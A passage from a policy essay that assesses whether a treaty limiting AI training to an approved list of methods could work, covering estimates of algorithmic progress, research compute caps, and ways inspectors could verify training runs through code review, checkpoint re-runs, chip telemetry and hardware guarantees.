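The ranges matter more than the central figures. Epoch AI's range alone puts the catch-up point anywhere from 1.2 to 6.6 years away. A regulator could not responsibly promise that a list with these thresholds would stay effective for even two years.

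Two other estimates are close to the original one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and researchers' estimate of around threefold, inferred from the prices of open models. Prices can be misleading, though. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, but the price of using a model also depends on chips and on how efficiently companies run it.

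MIRI picks a level of capability, finds the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute, and draws a line through them. The slope is the rate at which the required compute falls. This is close to what the formula requires, since a regulator needs to know how little compute someone could use to repeat a result that used to take a large run. But each line is based on only a few models, and the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that, taken literally, this implies training efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, per year.

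Such estimates may also include distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to match existing models but doesn't by itself let a developer surpass them. The fastest rates may therefore apply only up to the level of the best models available when the list begins. Progress could be slower beyond that level, where a dangerous model would presumably be.

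#### The break in OpenAI's data

The average rate can also change suddenly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the prediction error of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code after pre-training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

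This doesn't mean that g rose sevenfold, because both larger runs and better methods reduce the error, and the fit doesn't separate the two. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) thinks the break is largely due to timing, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research along with its unused compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the curve hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved a great deal through post-training. He also mentions, but doubts, a concern that the break is an artifact of the measurement.

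I find gw's explanation plausible, but it would not reassure a regulator. Anyone who had estimated progress from the nearly flat part of the curve would have scheduled the next threshold review far too late.

Pachocki proposed that companies use prediction error to set common limits, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. For large runs, prediction error has an advantage over FLOP because a better training method lowers the error and so brings the developer closer to the limit. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that prediction error has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, such as taking no account of reinforcement learning. It also wouldn't help with runs below the monitored threshold, because nobody would be checking their error.

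### Gains that depend on scale

The list of approved methods would be more likely to work if new methods helped large runs much more than small ones, because uninspected runs would then gain little from open research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that this is partly true.

Researchers trained small language models with and without innovations such as newer optimizers and ways of representing a word's position, and measured how much compute each model needed to reach the same error. Together, these innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Even after adding other studies' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain.

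They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the architecture it largely replaced in language models, at several sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. When they extended the trend to the compute of notable models in 2023, they got a 352-fold gain for the early Transformer. A better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more data also helped more at larger scales. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct.

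The study's 2023 figure for "large scale" is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just above the monitored threshold in the MIRI draft, so a developer who stays below that threshold would still get most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale. Given their result, a threshold of 10^16 or 10^18 FLOP would protect a list much better, but inspectors couldn't enforce it.

The study is more encouraging about the rate of future progress. The compute used by notable models has grown about fourfold each year, so an old innovation whose benefit grows with scale looks more valuable every year even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. As these models grow, their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Under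 an approved list, uninspected runs can't grow, and the fair comparison is with the listed methods, which would include the Transformer.

Excluding the switch to the Transformer, the gains in their reconstruction multiply to about tenfold over the six years from 2017 to 2023, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, closing a hundredfold gap would take about 12 years. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out better data and assumes that nobody finds a successor to the Transformer. A new architecture with a gain similar to the Transformer's 352-fold would close the gap as soon as someone published it.

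Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the large-scale results depend on extrapolating a trend by about five orders of magnitude. It also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods don't explain well.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that growing compute may not distort the companies' own estimates much, because they probably compare each new model with the previous one. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the compute it used in 2025. Its new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones, but would have seemed 2.5 times as efficient if tested with the 2025 amount of compute. If real companies see differences of that size, fixing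 the compute of uninspected runs would lengthen the freeze by about a third.

#### Better data

Better data can also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which complicates setting a threshold. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training procedures had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

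The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would close in a little over seven years. This is slower than most estimates in the table, perhaps because Patel and Han tested only public pre-training methods, and only in small models.

The result implies that if the list leaves data mostly unrestricted, as a workable one probably must, small runs would catch up with large legal runs only through better methods, because better data would help both. If methods improve 3.7-fold every six years, catching up would take about 21 years. Capability would still rise in the meantime. Better data would make runs at the strict threshold about 1.5 times as efficient each year, so regulators would need to cut that threshold roughly fivefold after four years to keep capability where it was. The actual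 cut could be smaller, since Patel and Han think that careful selection of data may matter less for larger models.

### How much compute new methods take to develop

Some also hope that the monitored threshold will itself slow research, because researchers need large runs to develop better methods. Barnett tested this idea against history in a 2025 study, which Scher cites in his work on verification.

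Barnett listed 36 innovations in pre-training that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in those models or their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and estimated the speed of the hardware. About half the innovations would have been possible with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The table gives some of his estimates and how long 16 H100s would take to do the same amount of computation at their rated speed.

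| Innovation | What it does | FLOP for all experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters | 1.8 × 10^19 | 19 minutes |
| Transformer | Architecture of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up part of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |

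A permitted cluster could have done all of this in less than a day. Some innovations need many chips at once rather than a lot of computation. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across machines, used a negligible number of FLOP but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. An approved list would limit researchers even less than the caps he considered, because his caps apply to a researcher's total compute, whereas the MIRI draft's thresholds apply to each run. A laboratory could legally run a thousand experiments of 10^21 FLOP each with unlisted methods.

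His figures probably understate what the research required. They leave out unpublished failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. They also exclude post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would probably use it more carefully and look for methods that suit small models.

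The trend in compute use is more favorable to the list. Excluding innovations that took almost no computation, the compute used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks caps around that level might slow progress by then. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A method whose benefit grows with scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test, and the list would prohibit a large test. But researchers may also have used more compute simply because they had more of it.

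### Capping compute for research

A government could cap the total compute each company uses for research in a year. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes such a cap, with a tax that rises as the company approaches it. A separate limit on individual training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one very large model. Companies that made a convincing case for their safety could receive a higher cap.

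The essay estimates that final training runs use only about a tenth of companies' research and development compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments and tasks such as generating data. Limiting these would slow the development of better methods without the government deciding what anyone may study or publish. If a cap reduced the yearly gain from tenfold to threefold, the list in the MIRI draft would hold for 4.2 years instead of two.

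No evidence yet shows that a cap would have such a large effect, and Barnett's study suggests that many useful methods would escape it. The essay acknowledges that small innovations come from outside the big companies and that findings spread between companies. Slowing progress much might require a cap on the whole field. A cap on each company would also hold back the leaders more than their rivals, who could catch up.

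Limits on research compute would also be difficult to enforce, because that compute is scattered over many small jobs and a company might describe some of it as serving customers or divide itself into several firms. Inspectors could subtract the compute used for customers from the total a company owns and compare the remainder with its reports, but they would still depend on the company's account of what each job was for. An approved list of training methods requires them to examine only the large runs.

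Even so, the cap is probably the best supplement to a list for a government that wants to leave publication unrestricted, because it limits resources and would mainly affect a few companies with very large computing budgets.

### Research by AI systems

All these estimates describe research that people mostly did themselves. AI systems now do a growing share of it, which could raise g and reduce the compute that each discovery takes.

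AI that chose experiments better than people do would also weaken a cap on research compute. Suppose a model needed half as much experimental compute as human researchers to reach the same findings. A company using it could do as much research under the cap as it previously could with twice the compute, so regulators would have to halve the cap to restrict research as much as before.

How far AI could speed up research is uncertain. Epoch AI leans toward thinking that a shortage of training compute would hold automated researchers back, because much past progress may have come from using a few methods at ever larger scale. But it sees plenty of room for disagreement, and thinks the shortage may matter less for progress that comes from better data. Patel and Han mention a similar point by Ryan Greenblatt, that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find simply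 by running tests.

AI already seems to be speeding up progress substantially. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. If published training methods also began to improve twice as fast, two years of gains would arrive in one, so a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold and the list would hold for 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

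A model that could invent training methods by itself would cause a more basic problem. Training it might take tens of thousands of chips, but Barnett notes that running it takes only a few. Someone could then run a downloaded copy on a permitted cluster to search for ways to get more capable models from small training runs. Neither the approved list nor a cap on large companies would cover that work. A research ban would prohibit it, but Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to be far less effective once AI can do the research.

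## Checking that a run used only approved methods

Suppose a company declares a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the strict threshold in the MIRI draft. It plans to use the AdamW optimizer to train a Transformer with 20 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens, in a data center with 1,000 H100s. At 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, the run would take about 15 days. The Transformer and AdamW are both on the approved list.

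An inspector has to find out whether the company's code uses only listed methods, whether the chips really ran that code, and whether the company also did a run it didn't declare. Each question needs its own evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly distinguish confirming declared uses of chips from ruling out undeclared ones. They think rival governments could eventually check each other's compliance with rules on AI models, data and code. But much of the equipment needed doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it.

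### Reading the code and data

The company submits its training program before the run begins. AdamW takes about a dozen lines, but the program also loads data, divides the work among 1,000 chips and recovers when one of them fails. The inspector has to find the parts that determine the method and compare them with the list of approved methods.

Programmers can write the same method in many ways. One might write AdamW as a few lines of Python that update one matrix at a time. Another might write a low-level routine that updates every parameter at once, or split AdamW's running averages among the chips to save memory. These programs look very different but compute the same formula. But the code for Muon-SW differs from ordinary Muon's by only a few lines, so an unlisted method can look almost exactly like a listed one. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can tell, for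 every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output.

Inspectors can avoid part of this problem if developers arrange their code in a standard way. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that a training program has the structure of gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model's parameters. In slightly simplified form,

g_i = ∇L(f(W_i, X_i)) and W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i),

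where W_i stands for the model's parameters at step i and X_i for the data in that step. The function f is the model's architecture, L measures the error in its output, and g_i is the gradient. The function u is the optimizer, which turns the gradients so far into an adjustment.

The company would supply these functions separately, and inspectors would run each in isolation so that it could read only its proper inputs. Inspectors could also replace the company's gradient calculation with their own and check whether the results agree. Code split up this way may be slow, so the company could also submit the faster version it uses, and inspectors could check that both give nearly the same results.

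This structure doesn't identify the method, because it would fit Muon and many optimizers not yet invented as well as AdamW. However, it puts the optimizer in one place, where an inspector could compare it with the regulator's own copy of AdamW. If both turn the same gradients into the same adjustments, it doesn't matter how the company's engineers wrote theirs. Laboratories test encryption products against NIST's list in much the same way.

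The architecture is harder to check, because f can contain almost anything and the inspector has to decide whether it stays within the ranges the list allows. The data is even harder to check because nobody can read 4.2 trillion tokens, but inspectors can answer some questions well by sampling. If the rules cap computer code at 5 percent of the data, inspectors could use 10,000 random passages of equal length to estimate the true share to within about half a percentage point. A limit on AI-generated text is harder to enforce, since it depends on software that can recognize such text. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking the company to show where a random sample of its data came from, for example by giving its position in a public dataset.

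Human reviewers probably couldn't keep up, because the data center in this example could finish about three runs a day at 10^22 FLOP, the draft's monitored threshold. Scher suggests having AI systems read the code and report only what is relevant to compliance, with people stepping in when necessary. Inspectors would then need to be sure that the right review takes place every time, and that the AI reviewer is competent and resists manipulation.

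Counting FLOP is much easier than checking which methods a run used. The count is a single number, inspectors can estimate it from two independent sets of records, and an error of 10 percent seldom matters. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies already have the data to estimate how much compute a customer uses and to tell large-scale training from inference. They mostly cannot check a customer's code or data without seeing confidential material.

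### Training records

Code review shows only what the company says it will run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check this against what the chips actually ran. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would check that the recorded run produced the snapshots.

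*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces methods for checking the records. The developer gives inspectors a transcript containing the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model routinely saved during training. An inspector picks a segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints, then loads the earlier checkpoint and runs the declared code on the declared data. The inspector divides the distance between the result and the later checkpoint by the distance the parameters moved during the segment. A small ratio means the segment matches the record.

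A dishonest developer might invent a transcript for a run that never happened. Choi and colleagues make this harder by having the developer commit in advance to a random seed, a number that fixes both the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. The developer then can't choose either to produce a particular result.

They also devised a test that takes little compute and can be run on every segment. It relies on a model predicting a text unusually well just after training on it. The inspector measures how much the model's predictions improved on texts it did not train on, and finds the score that a tenth of those texts fall below. If the model trained on all the segment's texts, far fewer than a tenth of them should score that low. If 4 percent do, the developer may have skipped up to about 40 percent of the segment, since about a tenth of the skipped texts would score that low.

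Choi and colleagues tested their checks on GPT-2 and on models with up to a billion parameters. The checks added as little as 1.3 percent to the original run's compute. The researchers do not claim to have proved that the checks catch every forgery, and they expect inspectors to miss changes that affect only a few pieces of data.

Reinforcement learning is another problem because the model often generates its own training data during the run. Baker and colleagues note that a developer can't set the order of data in advance when the data doesn't exist yet. Inspectors would have to check both how the model produced the data and how the developer trained on it.

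### Getting the same answer twice

An honest company's records may not match a re-run exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how the developer divides the work. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that an auditor who repeats a correct computation may therefore get different bits.

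Inspectors could accept small differences between the developer's record and their own rerun of the computation. However, *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit fine-tuning, warns that a dishonest developer could then accumulate small changes that each pass the test. If inspectors can reproduce the computation exactly, any difference shows that the record is wrong or incomplete.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that inference can usually be reproduced exactly without slowing the chips down. Standard software gave identical outputs each time if the model, chip type, software versions, division of work and batch size (the number of inputs the chip handles together) stayed the same. The exceptions came from routines that add numbers in whatever order the results arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding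 of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values from part of a language model.

Cankaya did not test training, which makes more use of routines that run operations in an unpredictable order. Developers can choose routines with a fixed order instead. *OPEN-1B* made its whole pre-training run reproducible and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary processor or a consumer graphics chip, but the run's main matrix calculations were several times slower than with standard software. *ReplayAudit* uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic and reproduces fine-tuning exactly, as long as the auditor has matching hardware and software.

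The second approach seems better for the company in this example. If the company used arithmetic like that in *OPEN-1B*, its 15-day run could take a month or more. Under the second approach, inspectors would instead need a small cluster of the same chips and a complete copy of the company's software.

### How many segments to re-run

Suppose the company saves 10,000 checkpoints at equal intervals, so that each segment takes 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Suppose also that 1 percent of the segments deviate from the declared code. A randomly chosen segment has a 99 percent chance of being honest, so the probability that k re-runs find at least one deviation is about

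1 − (1 − 0.01)^k.

For k = 300, this is about 95 percent. The re-runs take 300 × 5 × 10^19 = 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3 percent of the original run. Based on MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for a run of 10^24 FLOP, they would cost around $15,000. Sixteen H100s could finish them in 11 days at their rated speed, or perhaps a month in practice.

The result depends heavily on how many segments deviate.

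| Deviating segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 re-runs find one | Re-runs needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100 percent | 29 |
| 100 | 95 percent | About 300 |
| 10 | 26 percent | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3 percent | 9,500 |

These figures assume that inspectors choose the segments at random after the company has committed to its records. The company could commit by giving inspectors a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The figures also assume that a deviating segment always fails the comparison, which is reasonable only if inspectors can reproduce the computation exactly or the deviation is large.

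Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed for re-runs but takes up more storage. Each checkpoint for this model would hold the parameters and AdamW's two running averages, about 240 gigabytes at standard precision, so 10,000 of them would fill 2.4 million gigabytes. Saving only 1,000 would cut the storage to a tenth but make each segment ten times as long, and inspectors would have to repeat about a quarter of the run to have the same chance of finding a 1 percent deviation.

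Random sampling works well against the secret use of a more efficient optimizer. If the company used Muon instead of AdamW throughout, every segment would deviate, and re-running any one of them would expose it. Using Muon for only 1 percent of the run would be harder to detect, but even if Muon is twice as efficient, the company would gain the equivalent of only about 1 percent more compute.

Inspectors should probably re-run all of post-training instead of sampling it, because a short phase can greatly change what a model can do. Fine-tuning often takes only about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, so a random sample might include just a few of its segments. In this example, re-running all of it would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a third as much as re-running the 300 random segments.

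A match in every sampled segment shows only that the declared code leads from one checkpoint to the next. If reviewers overlooked an unlisted method in that code, all 300 segments would still match. Inspectors would also need to compare the last checkpoint with the model the company later uses, since the company could present the records of one model and release another. The records also contain no information about runs that the company left out.

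Code review and re-running depend on each other. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might write code that gives the expected results in a re-run without training the model in the declared way. The standard structure for training programs is partly meant to prevent this. Baker and colleagues list many other checks, including whether the model improves about as fast as scaling laws predict, but say it's unclear which combination would rule out every false record.

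### Looking for undeclared runs

A company could declare one run honestly and carry out another, undeclared run on the same chips. Inspectors would start with a register of the chips at the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Lisa Thiergart, MIRI, 2025) warns that a determined cheater could defeat ordinary serial numbers, and suggests giving each chip a secret cryptographic key or identifying chips by tiny physical differences.

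Inspectors could then compare the chips' total working time with the time that the declared runs should have taken. Baker and colleagues calculate the latter as

chip-hours = declared FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per chip-hour × utilization),

where utilization is the share of the rated speed that the chips actually reach. At 40 percent utilization, the declared run accounts for about 350,000 chip-hours. But if the company's engineers reached 50 percent, they needed only 280,000. The other 70,000 would be enough for a second run of about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than ten times the monitored threshold. Inspectors could assume a higher utilization to be safe, but an honest company with less efficient software would then be unable to account for all its time.

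This kind of accounting can rule out another very large run but not one just above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors need to monitor the chips more closely. Article VII of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would require countries to accept continuous monitoring at declared sites, with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and possibly devices built into the chips. If the monitoring did not give enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

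Monitors can also use telemetry, here meaning readings of a chip's physical activity. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, because the chip also has to calculate the gradient. This affects the chip's power and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings, one second apart, from the counters on Nvidia chips during about 1,400 runs of training, inference and other work. They trained a classifier on these readings, which included power draw, temperature and memory use.

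The classifier distinguished training from other work 98.2 percent of the time. Ansari's April 2026 review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, had reported 95 percent accuracy for earlier classifiers when users cooperate, and noted that nobody had systematically tested them against users trying to hide their training. Rahman and Tajdari ran such tests in five rounds, devising new disguises and retraining the classifier each time. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips, even when it had never seen that kind of disguise. It did worst against someone who had studied an earlier version, detecting between 43 and 87 percent of new disguises.

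The classifier also raised false alarms, mistaking about 3 percent of other work for training. At that rate, if 1,000 chips were serving customers, about 30 would appear to be training in any half-minute. Inspectors would have to look for chips that set off the alarm repeatedly. The largest systems in the study had eight chips, so the results may not carry over directly to a data center with thousands.

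The classifier also can't distinguish AdamW from Muon. It is most useful when a company says its chips are serving customers, because any training would then be suspicious. During the 15 days of the declared run, telemetry should show training anyway, so it would help less with detecting a second run mixed in with the first. *ReplayAudit* uses telemetry to help decide which segments to re-run.

Runs at secret sites are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts. A copy of the data center in this example would draw only about a tenth of that. Sales records help, but they aren't enough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners and confirmed the location of only 15 percent. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and governments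 could do better with inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers. But as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, while inspectors could still monitor known sites.

### Hardware that enforces the rule

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, in which chips would do more of the checking themselves. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions would pass. The processor could sign statements about the work, such as that a run stayed below a certain number of FLOP, without revealing anything else. If someone tried to open the case, the processor would erase the secret keys that make its signatures believable, and it might permanently disable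 the AI chip.

A guarantee processor could also stop a run that breaks a rule. Petrie and colleagues mention checking architectures and training techniques, and blocking risky kinds of models above a low compute limit. Regulators might send every processor a new list of approved methods when they add or remove one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive an update about every three months. This would keep the list current, but if the American and Chinese governments both had to sign each update, a dispute between them could shut down data centers around the world.

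The processor would still have to identify the method from a stream of low-level instructions, in which the difference between two optimizers is even less obvious than in the original program. Baker and colleagues consider a related idea, devices that record samples of the traffic between chips, and say that nobody has yet worked out how to use those samples to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared code. A more practical design might let inspectors approve the code in advance and have the processor check that the chip runs exactly that version, though a company would then need a new approval even for a bug fix.

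Governments would also have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be public, but a factory could secretly make something different. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of finished chips, layer by layer, and scanning them with an electron microscope. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that an existing American certification for security chips could be a model for testing guarantee processors.

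Estimates of how long this would take vary widely.

| Technology | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Secure identity for each chip | 1 to 3 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Chips that stop working if someone tampers with them | 1 to 5 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Secure counting of FLOP on the chip | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Estimate cited by Ansari |

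MIRI first published the estimates for secure identities and tamper-proof chips in 2024. Ansari's April 2026 review still lists secure FLOP counters among technologies without working prototypes. Chips such as the H100 already count their operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for finding software faults, and an owner could probably falsify the counts. Opinions differ even more about hardware that rival governments could rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility."

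By Ansari's figures, secure FLOP counters would be widespread in five and a half to eight years. Under the MIRI draft's thresholds, small uninspected runs could have caught up with the largest legal ones by then. A government that adopted an approved list soon would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, training records and re-runs. Inspectors could begin visits almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification.

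### Keeping a company's methods secret

Companies would be giving some of their most valuable secrets to inspectors, including officials from a rival country. A company might fear that the inspectors would pass its methods to competitors, and a government might fear that they would help a foreign military.

An approved list reduces the confidentiality problem a little, because a company can't keep an optimizer secret if the list includes its formula. But the code also reveals the company's settings and how it prepares its data, which may be worth more than the optimizer. The checkpoints are even more sensitive, since anyone who copied the last one would have the finished model. Choi and colleagues assumed that the inspector would keep all this confidential and left how to protect it to later research.

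Chipmakers already sell a partial solution called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program they have both examined on data that each keeps from the other. The chip releases only the result. An inspector's program could read the company's code and checkpoints and report only "pass" or "fail." The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that current versions would withstand every government's attempts to break in.

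Two governments could also jointly build and guard a small data center for inspections. The company would bring its code and checkpoints there, both sides would watch the re-runs, and only the verdict would leave the building. The sampling example suggests this is affordable, since 16 H100s could do the work in about a month. Several such clusters could check more runs or give results sooner.

China might not trust a cluster of American chips, even if both sides guarded the building well. Cankaya's method of imitating one chip on another could help if someone extended it to training, but it would be slow. With Cankaya's figures for a fast server processor and a tenfold slowdown for the imitation, 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP would take about 300 processors a year. Inspectors might use this method on a few segments to check that the American chips were giving correct results.

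Inspectors also need to keep their AI reviewer secret, because a company that obtained it could keep revising its code and testing it against the reviewer until it passed. Telemetry raises fewer secrecy concerns, because inspectors never see the code, data or parameters. But for the same reason, it can't show whether a method is on the approved list.

### Compared with a FLOP cap or a research ban

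Inspectors enforcing a FLOP cap mainly need to know how many chips a company has, how long the chips ran and whether they were used for training. Inspectors enforcing a list of approved methods also need the code, data and checkpoints. Those enforcing a research ban also need to know what scientists are working on, which can mean interviewing them and tracking their jobs.

| Task | FLOP cap | Approved list | Research ban |
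|---|---|---|---|
| Find secret sites | Those large enough for an illegal run | Those large enough for an illegal run | Those large enough for an experiment |
| Review training code and data | Seldom | For every run above the monitored threshold | For large runs and for research at AI companies |
| Re-run parts of training | To settle doubts about a run's size | Routinely | To confirm what large runs did |
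| Screen what people ask AI models to do | No | No | Yes, to find AI systems doing banned research |
| Review research plans and papers | No | No | Probably |

Scher's catalog of possible measures for enforcing a research ban includes several that are far more intrusive than reading training code, including software that monitors employees' computers, lie detectors and sting operations. Governments would not need every measure. Screening requests to AI models would work well only if it covered nearly every relevant chip, since a research model can run on a few of them. An approved list of training methods allows this kind of research, so inspectors could ignore it.

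In the combined form, the same code review serves both rules, so a government with a research ban would probably want to do most of this work anyway. A government that starts with a FLOP cap would have to build the system for code review and re-runs from scratch.

The amount of checking depends largely on the monitored threshold. At 10^22 FLOP, inspectors could receive about three runs a day from one data center with 1,000 H100s. At 10^23, they could receive only about one every three days, which a small team might be able to examine properly. But developers could then use unlisted methods in runs ten times as large without inspection, and those runs would catch up with the largest legal ones in half the time.

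## Capability gains that a list of training methods does not reach

Even if inspectors caught every unlisted method in every large training run, AI systems could still become more capable, because people could run a finished model for longer on each problem, retrain it in small runs, or build something that doesn't count as training. Foreign developers may also ignore the list. A plain FLOP limit has most of these weaknesses too, so they are only partly arguments against an approved list. But some get worse when research stays open, and a few come from how a list defines a method.

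### More computation for a finished model

A user can get better answers from a model by letting it write out a longer chain of reasoning, or by asking it the same question many times and keeping the best answer. Software around the model can give it tools, such as a web browser, and notes from earlier work, or split a task among several copies of it. None of this changes the model's parameters, so the MIRI draft's definition of methods excludes it. The computation involved also doesn't count toward the draft's thresholds, because it isn't part of a training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared compute thresholds in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference either.

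The gains can be large, but they vary widely by task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of hard problems. They kept each model's parameters fixed, raised the number of tokens it could use, and let it submit answers repeatedly. The table gives average gains in percentage points, except HealthBench's token gain, which is in the test's own points. The gains in the last two columns overlap, so they can't be added together.

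| Test | Subject | Token limit, usual and raised | Gain from more tokens | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
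| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. The gains from repeated answers are also larger than most users would get, because the researchers gave credit if any of a model's answers was right, while a user without an answer key would have to work out which one to trust. In half the runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was correct, which raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 9 points to 25. But some tasks allow this feedback without an answer key, since a model can run a program's tests or check whether a break-in worked. On a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens.

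Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that using ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as using five times as much pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in the MIRI draft, might then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 if it used 10,000 times the normal amount of inference. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping well before that, and that getting past such a plateau takes real research. The newer models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on FrontierMath generally kept improving at larger budgets than the two oldest did. A freeze on training would therefore probably also limit the gains from inference.

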